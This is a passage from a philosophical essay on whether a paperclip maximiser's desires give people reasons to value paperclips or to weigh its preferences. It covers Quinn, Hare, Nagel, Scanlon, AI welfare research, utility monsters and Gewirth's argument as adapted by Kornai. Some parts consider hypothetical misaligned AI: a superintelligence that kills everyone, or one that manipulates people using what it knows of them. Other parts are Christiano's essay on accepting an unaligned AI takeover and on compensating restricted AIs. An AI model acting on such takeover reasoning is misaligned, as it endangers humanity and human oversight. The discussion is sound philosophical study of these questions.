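The argument by cases leaves out another possibility. Someone could accept that reasons come from facts about the things people want, and then claim that being wanted is one of those facts. On this view, the machine would give paperclips a further merit. Before anyone built it, they were only useful, but afterwards an agent also values them, and everyone has some reason to take that into account.

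### Ten billion newly built paperclip-lovers

This view has strange results if people can manufacture agents that value things. Suppose each agent who values something adds one unit of reason for everyone to value it. Eight billion people who value human welfare then add eight billion units. If a company builds ten billion machines that love paperclips, perhaps by copying one program, everyone now has more reason to care about paperclips than about human welfare, everything else being equal. If a rival company then builds ten billion machines that hate paperclips, the reason to care about paperclips disappears. Everyone's reasons have changed twice, even though paperclips and the feelings of the eight billion people have stayed the same.

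If stronger desires count for more, one machine with an enormous desire could have the same effect as many machines, and its makers could presumably make that desire as strong as they liked. A company could then give everyone a reason to care about its product by building a machine that wanted it strongly enough. People might have reason to worry about such a company, but it is hard to believe that the machine's desire would give them a reason to care about the product.

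A similar trick causes trouble for preference utilitarianism, the view that people should satisfy preferences as fully as possible. *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* quotes a 2007 online discussion in which someone asked whether it would be much easier to change people's preferences than to change the universe. A superintelligent AI that added up everyone's satisfaction might kill everybody now alive and create new people who were easier to please. But the preference utilitarian asks people only to satisfy the new preferences, not to share them.

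The number of agents does matter. If ten billion more children were born, everyone would have new reasons to see that they got food and medicine, but not to develop a taste for whatever cartoons they liked. The example of the two companies challenges only the idea that each newly created agent adds to everyone's reasons to share its final goals, so these agents may still matter in other ways.

Another reply is to exclude artificial desires. This won't work as it stands, because all desires come from somewhere. A man might acquire a lifelong love of the smell of roses from one happy evening, and his friends could still please him with roses. If an engineer had given him the same love on purpose, it might matter to him just as much. A defender could instead exclude desires for pointless things, but would then need a standard for what is pointless that doesn't depend on how many agents want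 it. That standard would determine what people had reason to want, so the view would become ordinary objectivism.

Someone could also accept the result and say that everyone's reasons do change whenever a factory produces a new batch of minds. This view is not contradictory, and nothing in the example proves it false. But people who accept it give up the consistency that made the objection attractive. They can no longer claim to be merely applying to the machine a principle that people already apply to themselves, because almost nobody decides what to care about by counting who else cares.

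### Whether the machine has a reason of its own

So far, the argument has allowed that the machine may have a reason to make paperclips. The philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on radios casts doubt on even that. A strange state makes the man try to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music, the news or anything else. Quinn could not see how this state gave the man any reason to turn on a radio. It might help explain why he does it, but "it does not make the act sensible".

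Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, defend Quinn's verdict. They stress that the man acts on his beliefs rather than by reflex. He will go into a room because he believes it contains radios, and stay out if he believes they are wired to explosives. To that extent he resembles the paperclip maximiser, which also plans. But he doesn't feel drawn to turning on radios or uneasy about leaving them off. Smithies and Weiss say that if he considered why he was turning them on, he could only conclude that there was nothing to be said for it. They are discussing reasons that make an action rational from the agent's own point of view, and they think a person has such a reason only if reflection would make it rational for that person to believe they have it.

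Smithies and Weiss conclude that desires provide reasons only because they dispose people to have certain feelings, such as attraction and aversion. They call a creature an "affective zombie" if it has no such feelings but has inner states that motivate it just as feelings motivate other creatures. If the paperclip maximiser is an affective zombie, then on their account it has no reason to make paperclips and doesn't even desire them. The woman with the boat does feel attracted to her project, so people could consistently accept her answer and reject the machine's.

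The comparison between the machine and the man with the radios isn't perfect. His odd habit interrupts the rest of his life, and it seems senseless partly because he could be doing something he enjoys. The machine has no other projects. Smithies and Weiss also point out that he can learn about his disposition only by watching what he does, whereas a machine might be able to read its goal in its own code. They still hold that a mere disposition to do something doesn't count in favour of doing it, but a subjectivist who thinks that any coherent system of aims provides reasons will disagree. Such a subjectivist could say that the man's habit is a problem because it doesn't fit with anything else he cares about, and that the machine doesn't have this problem.

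Quinn's example therefore does not settle whether the machine has a reason to make paperclips. If it has none, the objection from consistency fails, because the machine has no reason that anyone else could share. If it has one, either because it has feelings or because coherent aims are enough to give it one, the argument by cases still applies.

### Difference and disagreement

People and the machine have different goals, but this need not mean that they disagree about what matters most. If they were arguing about whether welfare or paperclips mattered most, and neither could convince the other, a fair-minded observer might suggest that each side move a little towards the other's opinion.

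Yudkowsky denies that the machine has an opinion of this kind. He thinks two parties disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and at least one of them could be wrong about it. A paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser could agree exactly on how many paperclips and pencils each plan would produce, and each could accept that the other had reasoned flawlessly. They would then do different things without disagreeing about anything. One of his readers asked whether the two machines would still disagree about what to maximise. Another replied that they can't, because neither machine thinks there is something every agent should maximise.

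Arbital recommends thinking of a paperclip maximiser as answering only questions of fact, even when it rewrites its own code. On this view, it can take a person apart for their atoms without concluding that human life is worthless. Arbital contrasts this with treating "leads to more paperclips" as the machine's own version of "better". That framing leads people to ask why such an intelligent machine can't see that the human version is more justified, and they soon imagine it defending its own version by appeal to some higher standard.

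Yudkowsky's account of moral language makes it less obvious that people can disagree with each other. Richard Chappell raised this problem with an example in which Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. If Bob means only that his own values forbid it, Sally has not contradicted him. Yudkowsky answered that Bob can be mistaken about what his values imply, just as a programmer can know every line of a program and not know what it will print. Bob might have false beliefs about what a foetus can feel, or a religious upbringing that he now rejects might still affect his judgement. He and Sally also assume that they share enough values for the same arguments to persuade them both. If they are wrong about that, they only seem to disagree, but Yudkowsky thinks it would be extreme to assume that another human being's values are so different.

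### A test on Moral Twin Earth

Philosophers test this kind of account with a thought experiment adapted from an example by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. He imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks like water but has a different chemical make-up. The inhabitants call it "water". Most philosophers think that an inhabitant who said "Water is not H2O" would not be disagreeing with chemists on Earth, because the inhabitant and the chemists would be talking about different liquids.

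The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons replaced "water" with "right" in the Twin Earth thought experiment. Suppose people's use of "right" on Earth ultimately depends on which actions have the best results, while on Moral Twin Earth it depends on which actions respect certain duties. Otherwise, the two populations talk about right and wrong in much the same way. If "right" worked like "water", the two sides would be talking about different things. But *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a post on Chappell's blog, says people intuitively think the two sides are giving different answers to the same moral question.

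Horgan and Timmons (1996) make a similar argument with Martians in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*. They imagine that humans and Martians would each settle on a single moral theory after ideal reflection, but on different ones. If the two species met and began to trade and mix socially, they would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. Horgan and Timmons call theories that deny this "chauvinistic", because such theories tie the meaning of a word too closely to how one group uses it. They also describe a disagreement between Putnam and a philosopher they identify as Robert Nozick about whether governments may spend money on welfare. According to Putnam, his opponent thought even public schools were morally wrong. Both men had thought hard about the question, and more thought seemed unlikely to bring them together, but it would be very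 odd to conclude that they had never disagreed.

Horgan and Timmons were criticising certain moral realists, but their example is also awkward for Yudkowsky if he ties the meaning of "right" to human values. He could say that the Martians and the humans only seem to disagree, but many people will find that hard to believe. The example is less awkward for his claims about the paperclip maximiser. The inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth use "right" to judge actions, people and institutions, as English speakers do. A bare paperclip maximiser need not make such judgements. It doesn't blame people who make too few paperclips or feel guilty when it makes too few itself. The pebble-sorters, who fought a war over which heaps were correct, are much better candidates for creatures that disagree with humans about what matters.

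It is also unclear how much the intuition about Moral Twin Earth proves. Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, argues that it is no evidence about what moral words mean. English speakers know how to use English words, but the example requires a judgement about an imaginary language. Dowell also considers theories of meaning to be more like biology than like theories of knowledge, so it would be surprising if people could test them by consulting their intuitions about imaginary cases. This worry is reasonable, because although translators do make similar judgements about unfamiliar languages, they have much more evidence than a short description.

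Other critics think the example leaves out too much. In *Moore on Twin Earth*, Neil Levy argues that once we fill in the details, the inhabitants either agree with people on Earth or fail to disagree with them for some other reason. David Merli, in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), also thinks the story loses much of its force when told in full, but he suggests a way to keep a real conflict even if the two planets mean different things by "right". Before acting, a person has to reach a final "ought" that settles what to do, and he thinks this "ought" expresses an attitude rather than describing a fact. The two sides could then be opposed about what to do even if everything each of them said about "right" was true.

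Eklund (2012), in *Alternative Normative Concepts*, illustrates such a conflict with an imagined community whose "ought" guides action just as the English word does but picks out different actions. Its members are about to sacrifice an innocent child for the greater good. A visitor protests that they ought not to do it. They agree, but add that they ought to do it in their sense of the word. When the visitor insists that this isn't what they really ought to do, they agree again, and reply that what the visitor recommends isn't what anyone really ought to do in their sense. Everything the members say is true, yet the visitor may feel that they are missing something terribly important.

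It is hard to say what they are missing. If the visitor asks which actions are really right, the answer is trivially whichever actions the visitor's own word "right" picks out, and the others can answer the same way using their own word. Eklund concludes that either there is a further question nobody can put into words, or nothing remains to be settled once both sets of facts are known, in which case questions about what is right would seem less important than people thought. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) describes a similar problem for someone who visits Moral Twin Earth and learns both sets of norms but still has to decide which to consult.

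The machine's example can't help a person choose between morality and making paperclips, even if they know everything about both and so might seem to be in the visitor's position. It shows only that an agent can be guided by paperclips, which was never in doubt. If the machine doesn't disagree with anyone, it makes no claim for them to accept. If it does disagree, because its makers gave it something like moral beliefs, the fact that it holds those beliefs doesn't make them true.

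### The uncomfortable symmetry

Subjectivists who hold that the machine's desires give people no reason to want paperclips must also accept that people's desires give the machine no reason to want human welfare. A person can say that joy would be good even if nobody valued it, using "good" to mean the things that people care about. But the machine could make the same kind of claim about paperclips, and on the subjectivist view there is no reason independent of their desires to prefer either claim.

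Carlsmith illustrates this with an empty planet that a person and a paperclip maximiser discover at the same time. The person wants to turn it into a utopia and the machine wants to turn it into paperclips. Both refuse to divide it, trade or compromise, so they fight. On the subjectivist view, an impartial observer would see no difference between this fight and one between the paperclip maximiser and "Staply", a machine that maximises staples. Carlsmith stresses that the equal refusal to compromise matters. If the person had offered to share the planet, they would have differed from the machine in how they treated others as well as in what they wanted.

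The symmetry follows from the claim that neither side's desires give the other a reason, so it gives the person no reason to start wanting paperclips. Nor does it show that she should stop caring about utopia. A subjectivist who wants children to be happy usually wants it because of what happiness and misery are like for them, not because she has noticed the desire in herself. Learning that a machine could be indifferent to the children's happiness and misery doesn't change that. But the symmetry does seem to leave out something that people feel when they confront real cruelty.

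Carlsmith describes a group of bored men who beat up a homeless man for fun. Someone who came across them would want to say "Stop", and she would seem to have an authority over them that doesn't come from her preferences or theirs. She would mean more than that she disliked what they were doing or was ready to fight them. She also wouldn't be telling them that they would regret it if they thought more carefully, though a subjectivist might hope that this was true. Even a terrible mistake by someone's own standards, such as a man's refusal of chemotherapy, doesn't usually entitle other people to give him orders. Carlsmith worries that subjectivism can't explain the authority she seems to have over the men.

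Carlsmith also doubts that objective values would give anyone the authority to make demands of others. Suppose it is an objective truth that pleasure is the only thing worth maximising. A person who promotes pleasure is then right, and the paperclip maximiser is wrong, or at least pursuing something worthless. It still isn't clear that the person has the authority to demand that the machine maximise pleasure. She could correctly tell the men in the alley that they were failing to produce as much pleasure as possible, but she would only be informing them, much as if she told them they would regret the beating. An objectivist can say that the men are mistaken about what matters, which a subjectivist may not be able to say. But to explain why others may command them to stop, the objectivist also needs a claim about obligation, which a ranking of better and worse outcomes doesn't contain.

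Carlsmith tentatively suggests that some of this authority comes from norms that agents with very different values would have good reason to commit to and enforce, because the norms let them pursue their aims without destroying each other. The person who says "Stop" would then be speaking for those norms as well as for herself and the victim. A paperclip maximiser might also have reason to accept them without caring about human welfare, just as people could accept them without caring about paperclips. Carlsmith admits that this doesn't fully capture his reaction to the beating, which strikes him as simply wrong, whatever anyone has agreed to.

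## Whether the machine's preferences count for its own sake

People with no reason to want paperclips may still have a reason to care whether the machine's preference for them is satisfied. Many people think an impartial person should give weight to everyone's preferences, and it seems arbitrary to exclude one just because it is for paperclips. David Pearce, a philosopher who hopes that biotechnology will abolish suffering, defended a strong version of this view against Yudkowsky in the comments on *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), an online introduction to theories of rational choice.

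### Whether understanding a feeling means being moved by it

One example in the FAQ was a woman called Jane who chooses a burger. Pearce objected that the cow's preference not to have its throat slit was much stronger than Jane's preference for beef over a vegetarian burger. Jane favours her own preference because it is the only one she can feel, and Pearce called this an illusion of perspective, like the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. He thought a perfectly rational agent would understand every creature's experiences as accurately as its own, and then act on the stronger preference, whoever had it.

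Pearce compared Jane with someone who raids her own pension fund. That person can't feel the wishes of the pensioner she will become, but it would be irrational to ignore them. A commenter replied that a preference affects what an agent does only if something connects it to the agent's planning. Natural selection gave humans some concern for others, but a paperclip maximiser need not have any.

Yudkowsky replied that the machine could understand people perfectly and not care. It would know someone's deepest secrets if it needed them to persuade that person, but it would act on this knowledge only when that led to more paperclips. He had invented a murderous villain for a novel and knew exactly why the villain killed people, yet he felt no urge to do the same.

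Pearce thought that nobody fully understands agony without being profoundly disturbed by it, just as nobody knows what it is like to be a bat without having a bat's senses. A paperclip maximiser that was not disturbed by agony would therefore not have fully understood it. If the machine came to feel agony itself, he couldn't see how its goals would stay the same.

Other commenters suggested that the machine might contain suffering without being motivated by it. To predict a suffering person accurately, it might have to simulate them in such detail that the simulation suffered too, which Yudkowsky thought quite likely. But if the simulation didn't affect the machine's plans, the machine would keep making paperclips.

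Part of this dispute is about what "understand" means. Yudkowsky seems right that a machine could understand agony without minding it, if understanding means being able to predict and explain. The exchange didn't settle whether a mind could know what agony feels like and remain unmoved. Pearce mentioned that heroin reportedly produces bliss without desire, which seems to count against his own view. Yudkowsky answered that the thought of the bliss makes people want the drug again later. Agony may be different, since it is very hard to imagine being in agony and not wanting it to stop.

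Even if Pearce is right about agony, a machine that had never felt it could still plan very well, so his argument does little to weaken the orthogonality thesis. It matters more for the question about reasons, because an agent that doesn't know what agony is like may be missing a reason to prevent it.

One commenter thought Pearce's argument proved too much, because it would also give people a reason to want paperclips. If fully understanding a feeling means being moved by it, someone who fully understood a machine that adored paperclips would apparently have to start making them. But Pearce had distinguished paperclips from agony. Experimenters could make a man adore paperclips by linking the thought of them to his brain's pleasure centres, and could end the adoration by cutting the link. The badness of agony doesn't depend on a link to anything else.

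So for Pearce, the machine matters only because of how it feels. He accepted that if a shortage of paperclips caused it superhuman anguish, that anguish would take precedence over "mere human despair". Everyone would then have a very strong reason to help the machine, but paperclips would matter only because they relieved its anguish.

### Imagining oneself in the machine's place

R. M. Hare argued for a similar impartiality in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He asked people to imagine being in someone else's position, with that person's wants as well as their circumstances. According to Hare, nobody fully knows what that would be like until they have a preference, as strong as the other person's, about what should happen to them if they were in that position. He also thought that moral judgements are universal, so someone who says "I ought to do this to you" must accept the same treatment if the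 roles are reversed. He concluded that anyone who makes moral judgements must weigh other people's preferences as if they were their own.

In one of R. M. Hare's examples, a driver wants to park where somebody has left a bicycle. Suppose the driver's preference for moving it has a strength of 5, and the owner's preference for leaving it there has a strength of 2. If the driver fully imagines being the owner, he has both preferences, and the stronger outweighs the weaker, so he may move the bicycle. If there were three bicycles and each owner had the same preference, the owners' preferences would add up to 6, and he should park somewhere else.

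Suppose the driver imagines being a paperclip maximiser that wants some wire from his garage. He comes to prefer that, if he were the machine, he should get the wire. This may give him a reason to hand it over, but it doesn't make him value paperclips for their own sake, just as he doesn't come to value the bicycle for its own sake.

Hare thought that to call an imagined person "I" is already to care about that person's preferences. Even this first step of his argument is doubtful. Suppose a father learns that an illness will soon make him care only about paperclips. He can imagine this future vividly, knowing that the paperclip-lover will be him, and still want his savings to go to his children. He doesn't seem to want his future self to have the money. Hare could reply that the father does acquire this preference, but that his love for his children outweighs it. No obvious test would show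 who is right.

Hare's best-known difficulty is the fanatic. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he imagined a Nazi so committed to killing Jews that he would want to die himself if he turned out to be Jewish. Nobody can accuse this man of making an exception for himself. Hare later answered that, in any realistic case, the victims' preferences would outweigh the fanatic's. If one man's wish to kill were stronger than all his victims' wishes to live, Hare's method would imply that he should get his way, but Hare didn't expect anyone to meet such a man. This answer is less reassuring about machines, because engineers might build one with a far stronger preference than any human has.

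Hare also accepted that his argument doesn't apply to an amoralist, who makes no moral judgements. A bare paperclip maximiser is an amoralist in this sense, so people might have to give weight to its preferences even though it gave none to theirs.

Philosophers who base value on preferences also disagree about where the value lies. In 1996 Wlodek Rabinowicz and Jan Österberg distinguished two views. On the first, the value lies in the satisfaction of the preference, and the model for valuing is a spectator who is glad when a stranger gets her wish. On the second, the value lies in the thing she wished for, and the model is a participant who enters into everyone's projects and sees each from the inside.

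The participant's view is the more serious challenge because it would make paperclips valuable in themselves as long as the machine wanted them. But it would let the company with ten billion paperclip-loving machines make paperclips more valuable just by building the machines. An impartial person can avoid this result by taking the spectator's view, which still gives the machine's preference as much weight as anyone else's equally strong preference.

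### The mountain and the monument

Some strong preferences seem to give other people only weak reasons to care whether they are satisfied. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that if he has a bad headache, everyone has a reason to want it to stop. If he badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro, he has a reason to try, which may even be stronger than his reason to get rid of a headache, but other people have little or no reason to care whether he reaches the top.

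Nagel thought that pain is bad whatever aims the sufferer has chosen, whereas reaching a mountain's summit matters only because a climber has made it his aim. The machine's interest in paperclips looks more like the climber's interest in the summit. A friend might still hope that the climber succeeds because failure would make him miserable, and someone might hope for the same reason that a machine with feelings gets its paperclips. In both cases the reason comes from the misery, so it would disappear if the climber or the machine took failure calmly.

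In his 1975 article "Preference and Urgency", the philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man evidently wants the monument more than he wants food, but he has a stronger claim to other people's help in getting enough to eat than in building the monument. Scanlon held that the strength of a claim depends on how urgent the need is, and that how strongly the person wants something doesn't settle this.

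A paperclip maximiser might give up electricity it needed to keep running in return for more paperclips. That would show how much it wanted them, but not how much anyone owed it. It is harder to say what the machine would urgently need, because it values even its own survival only as a means to paperclips. It may have no need more urgent than making them. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that what is good for an AI can be very different from what is good for a human being. A list of urgent needs that suited humans might therefore leave out whatever mattered most to the machine.

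### Whether the machine has any welfare

If nothing can be good or bad for the machine, nobody can help it for its own sake. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some existing "language agents" may already have welfare. These agents combine a language model with a program that stores memories and goals as text and uses them to plan. One of them, in a simulated town, had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked them what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think most theories of desire imply that such an agent wants to hold the party, and the same theories would imply that a paperclip maximiser wants paperclips.

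Whether getting what it wants is good for the machine depends on what welfare is. According to hedonism, welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that language agents can feel pleasure if it is a distinctive kind of conscious feeling. But many philosophers of welfare think an experience is pleasant because whoever has it wants to have it. On that view, a machine that kept track of its own experiences and wanted some of them might feel pleasure.

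If hedonism is true, people could benefit the machine without making any paperclips, by giving it a false count. If it never found out, the false count would please it as much as a true one. The machine would try to prevent this, because it wants paperclips, not pleasure. But a hedonist would have to say that the deception did it no harm.

On the desire-satisfaction account, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The false count would then be worthless to the machine, while real paperclips would benefit it. But some versions count only certain desires. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that some philosophers focus on what people want their own lives to be like overall. Parfit illustrated the appeal of such a restriction with a man who meets a seriously ill stranger and wants her to recover. If she recovers and he never hears about it, it is odd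 to say that his life has gone better. Paperclips in a distant galaxy might likewise have too little to do with the machine's life to make it go better.

The philosopher Chris Heathwood defends another version, in which only things that genuinely attract a person can benefit them. This excludes mere dispositions to act, such as that of Quinn's man who turns on radios. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might count as genuinely attracted to an action when it chose the action by working out how to achieve its basic goals. A paperclip maximiser would pass this test, because it chooses all its actions that way.

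The test seems too easy to pass, though. It can distinguish a reasoned choice from a habit, but it doesn't assess the agent's basic goals. The man with the radios would pass too if he planned carefully to turn on as many as he could, and it would still be hard to see what good it did him. Smithies and Weiss, who think desire requires feelings of attraction, would say the machine needs such feelings as well as plans.

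According to objective list theories, certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for whoever has them. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser would know a great deal. Turning a planet into paperclips might also be an achievement, if pointless achievements count. But knowledge and achievement would be just as good for a machine that made staples, so on these theories nobody has a special reason to provide paperclips.

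Many people would object that a machine without consciousness can't have welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply by imagining a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. They argue that if its successes don't benefit it, adding a single unchanging experience of a white field, or even a constant mild pleasure, wouldn't make them benefit it. So it is hard to see why consciousness itself should be required for welfare. They add that someone whose wishes come true while they are unconscious could naturally say on waking that their life had improved.

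The white field example is a good objection to the view that any consciousness at all is enough for welfare. It is weaker against the view that consciousness has to be part of the benefit, for example because success is good for people only if they can feel glad about it. The sleeper example has the same weakness, because the sleeper wakes up and is glad. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini regard the view that desire or knowledge requires consciousness as a minority position, but don't claim to have refuted it. They conclude only that people should give significant probability to the idea that some AIs have welfare, and should be very cautious about harming them.

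They also suggest a rule of thumb for people who think ethics exists to help agents live together. If a new kind of agent has goals that conflict with human goals, and political institutions could reduce the conflict, people should provisionally treat the agent as having welfare. This rule could cover a paperclip maximiser that was willing to keep an agreement. But the rule seems to give a better reason to make peace with the machine than to care about it for its own sake.

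### How strong a preference can be

Even if the machine has welfare, an impartial person still needs to know how much weight to give its preference. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, warn that some digital minds, which they call "super-beneficiaries", might gain far more than humans from the same resources. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gained so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Digital minds could come close to this in several ways. For example, if the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one.

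Some digital minds might be very easy to please. An engineer could give one a preference that there be at least fourteen stars, which would already be satisfied. Some theories exclude preferences like this as unreasonable, along with sadistic ones, and they would probably exclude a preference for endless paperclips too. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that engineers could avoid the restriction by building minds that wanted love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfying those preferences in virtual reality using few resources.

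Preferences of superhuman strength are harder to make sense of. An agent's choices don't reveal how strong its preferences are compared with anyone else's. Suppose U is a machine's utility function and an engineer replaces it with

V = aU + b

where a is any positive number and b is any number at all. The machine will make exactly the same choices as before. With U as the number of paperclips, a plan that produces 500,000 on average beats one that produces 300,000. If the engineer multiplies every score by a million, the totals become 500 billion and 300 billion, and the machine still chooses the first plan. Its preference for paperclips is no stronger in any sense that affects its behaviour.

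An engineer can't create a powerful moral claim just by writing larger numbers in a program, because comparing the machine with a person requires putting their preferences on a common scale. A simple method would score each agent's worst possible outcome as 0 and its best as 1. Suppose the machine could have at most 10^30 paperclips and values each one equally. A gift of a million would then raise its score by only 10^-24. If curing a painful illness raised a person's score by 0.1, the cure would count for 10^23 times as much as the gift.

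This method protects people from the machine's demands in everyday cases, but it gives the machine a strong claim to the rest of the universe. People who wanted only long, happy lives on Earth could score close to 1 with a single planet, while the machine would need nearly everything else to score that high.

Shulman and Bostrom have other objections to methods that give all agents an equal say. A thermostat might get as much weight as a person, and the methods ignore the emotions people usually use to judge how strongly someone wants something. Another approach would weight agents by their bargaining power, but they think this comes too close to "might makes right". They don't settle on a method, but they think that digital minds could have very strong moral claims, that ignoring those claims could be a moral catastrophe, and that satisfying them naively could be a disaster for humanity.

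### Caring about the machine without trusting it

An agent can matter morally even if it would be a terrible idea to give it power. Paul Christiano made this distinction in a 2018 essay about when people should be happy for an unaligned AI, one that isn't trying to do what they want, to take over. He separated two properties that an AI might have:

- its preferences are ones that people would consider it morally good to satisfy
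- it matters morally in its own right, for example because it can suffer.

The welfare of a conscious paperclip maximiser might matter even if people should not be happy with its choices. Christiano worried that compassionate people would move from the reasonable claim that they should care about an AI's welfare to the claim that they should be happy with whatever it chose to do. Companies might also be able to build AIs that seemed so sympathetic that anyone who doubted them looked like a monster.

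Christiano thought people were too quick to compare AIs with children, who will grow up and make their own kind of art. In his view, it would be just as accurate to compare them with corporations and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe, maximising something like profit.

He still thought some unaligned AIs would be "good successors", meaning that he would rather hand one of them control than accept a 10% chance of human extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. His main example was a civilisation that had evolved inside a simulation of the Earth. He argued that people should treat it as they would want more powerful aliens to treat them, and could test beforehand whether it would do the same for others. Very tentatively, he guessed that good successors could recover about 25% of the value that people would otherwise lose by building unaligned AI, though he thought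 further reflection might lower this to zero or raise it above 90%.

A paperclip maximiser is unlikely to be a good successor, and Christiano agreed that handing it the universe would be a problem. But it may be a poor guide to what unaligned AIs would be like. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a later essay that discusses Christiano's, calls the paperclip maximiser a stereotyped image and suggests that this image explains much of the belief that a future run by unaligned AIs would have very little value.

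People might still owe something to a machine they had good reason to stop. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if people create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting them threaten humanity. As a partial solution, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a misaligned AI might deserve compensation for restrictions imposed on it for public safety, and that people could save a copy and compensate it later, when this was safe. For a paperclip maximiser, the obvious compensation would be paperclips. People would be making them to repay the machine, and would have no reason to make more than they owed.

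In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith defends giving other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake, but he rejects pure preference utilitarianism, partly because it would give weight to sadists' preferences. He is also unusually open to tolerating agents that aren't conscious, since he doubts that the current concept of consciousness is clear enough to matter so much morally. Aliens might have their own concept, which he calls being "schmonscious", and decide that humans don't qualify.

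Carlsmith separates two fears about paperclip maximisers. One is that they will kill people and steal their property, which people may resist with force, as they would an invader. The other is that they will fill most of the universe with paperclips. To consider the second fear by itself, he returns to his imaginary sect of paperclip-lovers. He imagines that they work harder and cooperate better than everyone else, and gradually become the most powerful group without breaking a law or cheating anyone. They leave everyone else safe and comfortable, but turn most of the future's resources into paperclips.

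He thinks this would be a "catastrophic waste of potential", though a very different kind of wrong from murder, if it is a wrong at all. Other people could compete with the sect for an uninhabited planet, but he doesn't think a difference in values would justify seizing the sect's warehouses. He would also mostly leave alone a peaceful alien civilisation that spent everything it had on paperclips, as long as nobody there was suffering. He would do this out of respect for the aliens, though he thinks joy, beauty and love would be much better uses of the same resources.

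## Whether being an agent commits one to respecting other agents' ends

Carlsmith would leave a peaceful civilisation of paperclip-makers alone out of respect, but someone who felt no such respect could ask why they should. Several philosophers have tried to answer by arguing that acting for reasons commits any agent to accepting some reason to respect or help other agents. If such an argument worked, people would have reasons to respect the paperclip maximiser even if they didn't care about it, and the maximiser would have reasons to respect people even though it cares only about paperclips.

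### From having a purpose to claiming a right

The philosopher Alan Gewirth gave a very detailed argument of this kind in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He tried to show that agents contradict themselves if they deny that others have rights. His argument addresses one agent at a time and uses only what that agent must accept from its own point of view. Adapted slightly from the outline that András Kornai (2014) gives in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, it runs:

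1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose at all.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must claim a right to them.
6. The ground of my claim is that I am an agent with purposes.
7. So I must accept that every such agent has the same right.

Freedom here means control over one's own behaviour, both in the moment and in the long run. Well-being is whatever else an agent needs in order to act. "Good" in step 2 means only that the agent thinks the purpose worth pursuing, so a paperclip maximiser seems to satisfy the early steps. It has a purpose, and it needs electricity and working parts to achieve it. Arbital's editors might object even to step 2, since on their account the machine never judges that paperclips are good.

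The argument's main problems begin at step 5. Gewirth thought that if I don't claim a right to my freedom, I must accept that other people may take it away, and so accept that I may lack something I have just said I must have. But I can need something without thinking that anybody wrongs me by taking it. Suppose two lost hikers reach the last bottle of water together. Each needs it to survive, and each can try hard to get it without believing that the other has a duty to stand back. Similarly, the machine can guard its power supply without claiming that anyone owes it electricity.

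The move from my claim to yours also depends on what step 5 has established. If I really have a right because I am an agent, then other agents have it too. But perhaps I only have to accept that, from my point of view, other people's interference is something to prevent. Applied to everyone, this implies only that each agent has a reason to prevent interference with itself, which gives me no reason to respect your freedom. Gewirth therefore needs me to claim a full moral right at step 5, and my needs alone don't seem to force me to do that.

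### A theorem to restrain machines

Kornai hoped to limit the danger from AI by turning Gewirth's 380 pages into a proof that a computer could check. He thought physical safeguards could never be reliable enough. He estimated that keeping the danger below that of natural mass extinctions would require a machine to make no more than one error in 10^64 logical operations, whereas the best physical measurements are accurate to about 12 digits. A mathematical proof gives a stronger guarantee. For example, no machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its intelligence or utility function, because mathematicians have proved it impossible. Kornai wanted a proof that would bind machines to Gewirth's principle just as firmly, and wrote that it would "actually trump the Orthogonality Thesis" for machines able to follow it.

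The comparison with geometry fails because a machine that ignores the proof that circles can't be squared still can't square one. A proof of Gewirth's principle would show that an agent contradicts itself when it violates others' rights, but the agent could still violate them. E. J. Bond objected that Gewirth's argument reduces moral evil to logical error. Kornai welcomes this, because more competent machines would then be less wicked. Yet he admits that the pain of contradiction is "relatively mild" and that people live with it all the time, for instance when they think "I know I shouldn't, but" and eat cheesecake anyway.

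Kornai also has a more speculative idea for ensuring that machines follow Gewirth's principle. Suppose someone proved that any system of logic that could prove more than the one used for Gewirth's argument would also prove his conclusion. Machines with more powerful reasoning would then all accept the principle, and Kornai expects that they would outcompete and restrain machines that rejected it. He offers no proof of this theorem. Even with one, a machine might derive the principle without being motivated to act on it, and continue making paperclips. To rule that out, Kornai would also need something like universal internalism.

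Kornai also worries that a machine might accept the principle without realising that it covers people. Humans have long excused their treatment of goldfish by supposing, wrongly, that goldfish remember only the last three seconds, and a superintelligence might think of humans in a similar way. A loose coalition of programs might also deny that it has a single "I" for the argument to start from.

Armstrong cites Kornai's work as an example of the "surprisingly common" argument that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally. He doesn't examine the steps of Gewirth's argument, and relies instead on his general case that efficient agents with almost any goal could exist. That case is a good defence of the orthogonality thesis, but it doesn't settle Gewirth's question, because it doesn't show that the machine would have no reason to respect people.

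### Valuing whatever can value

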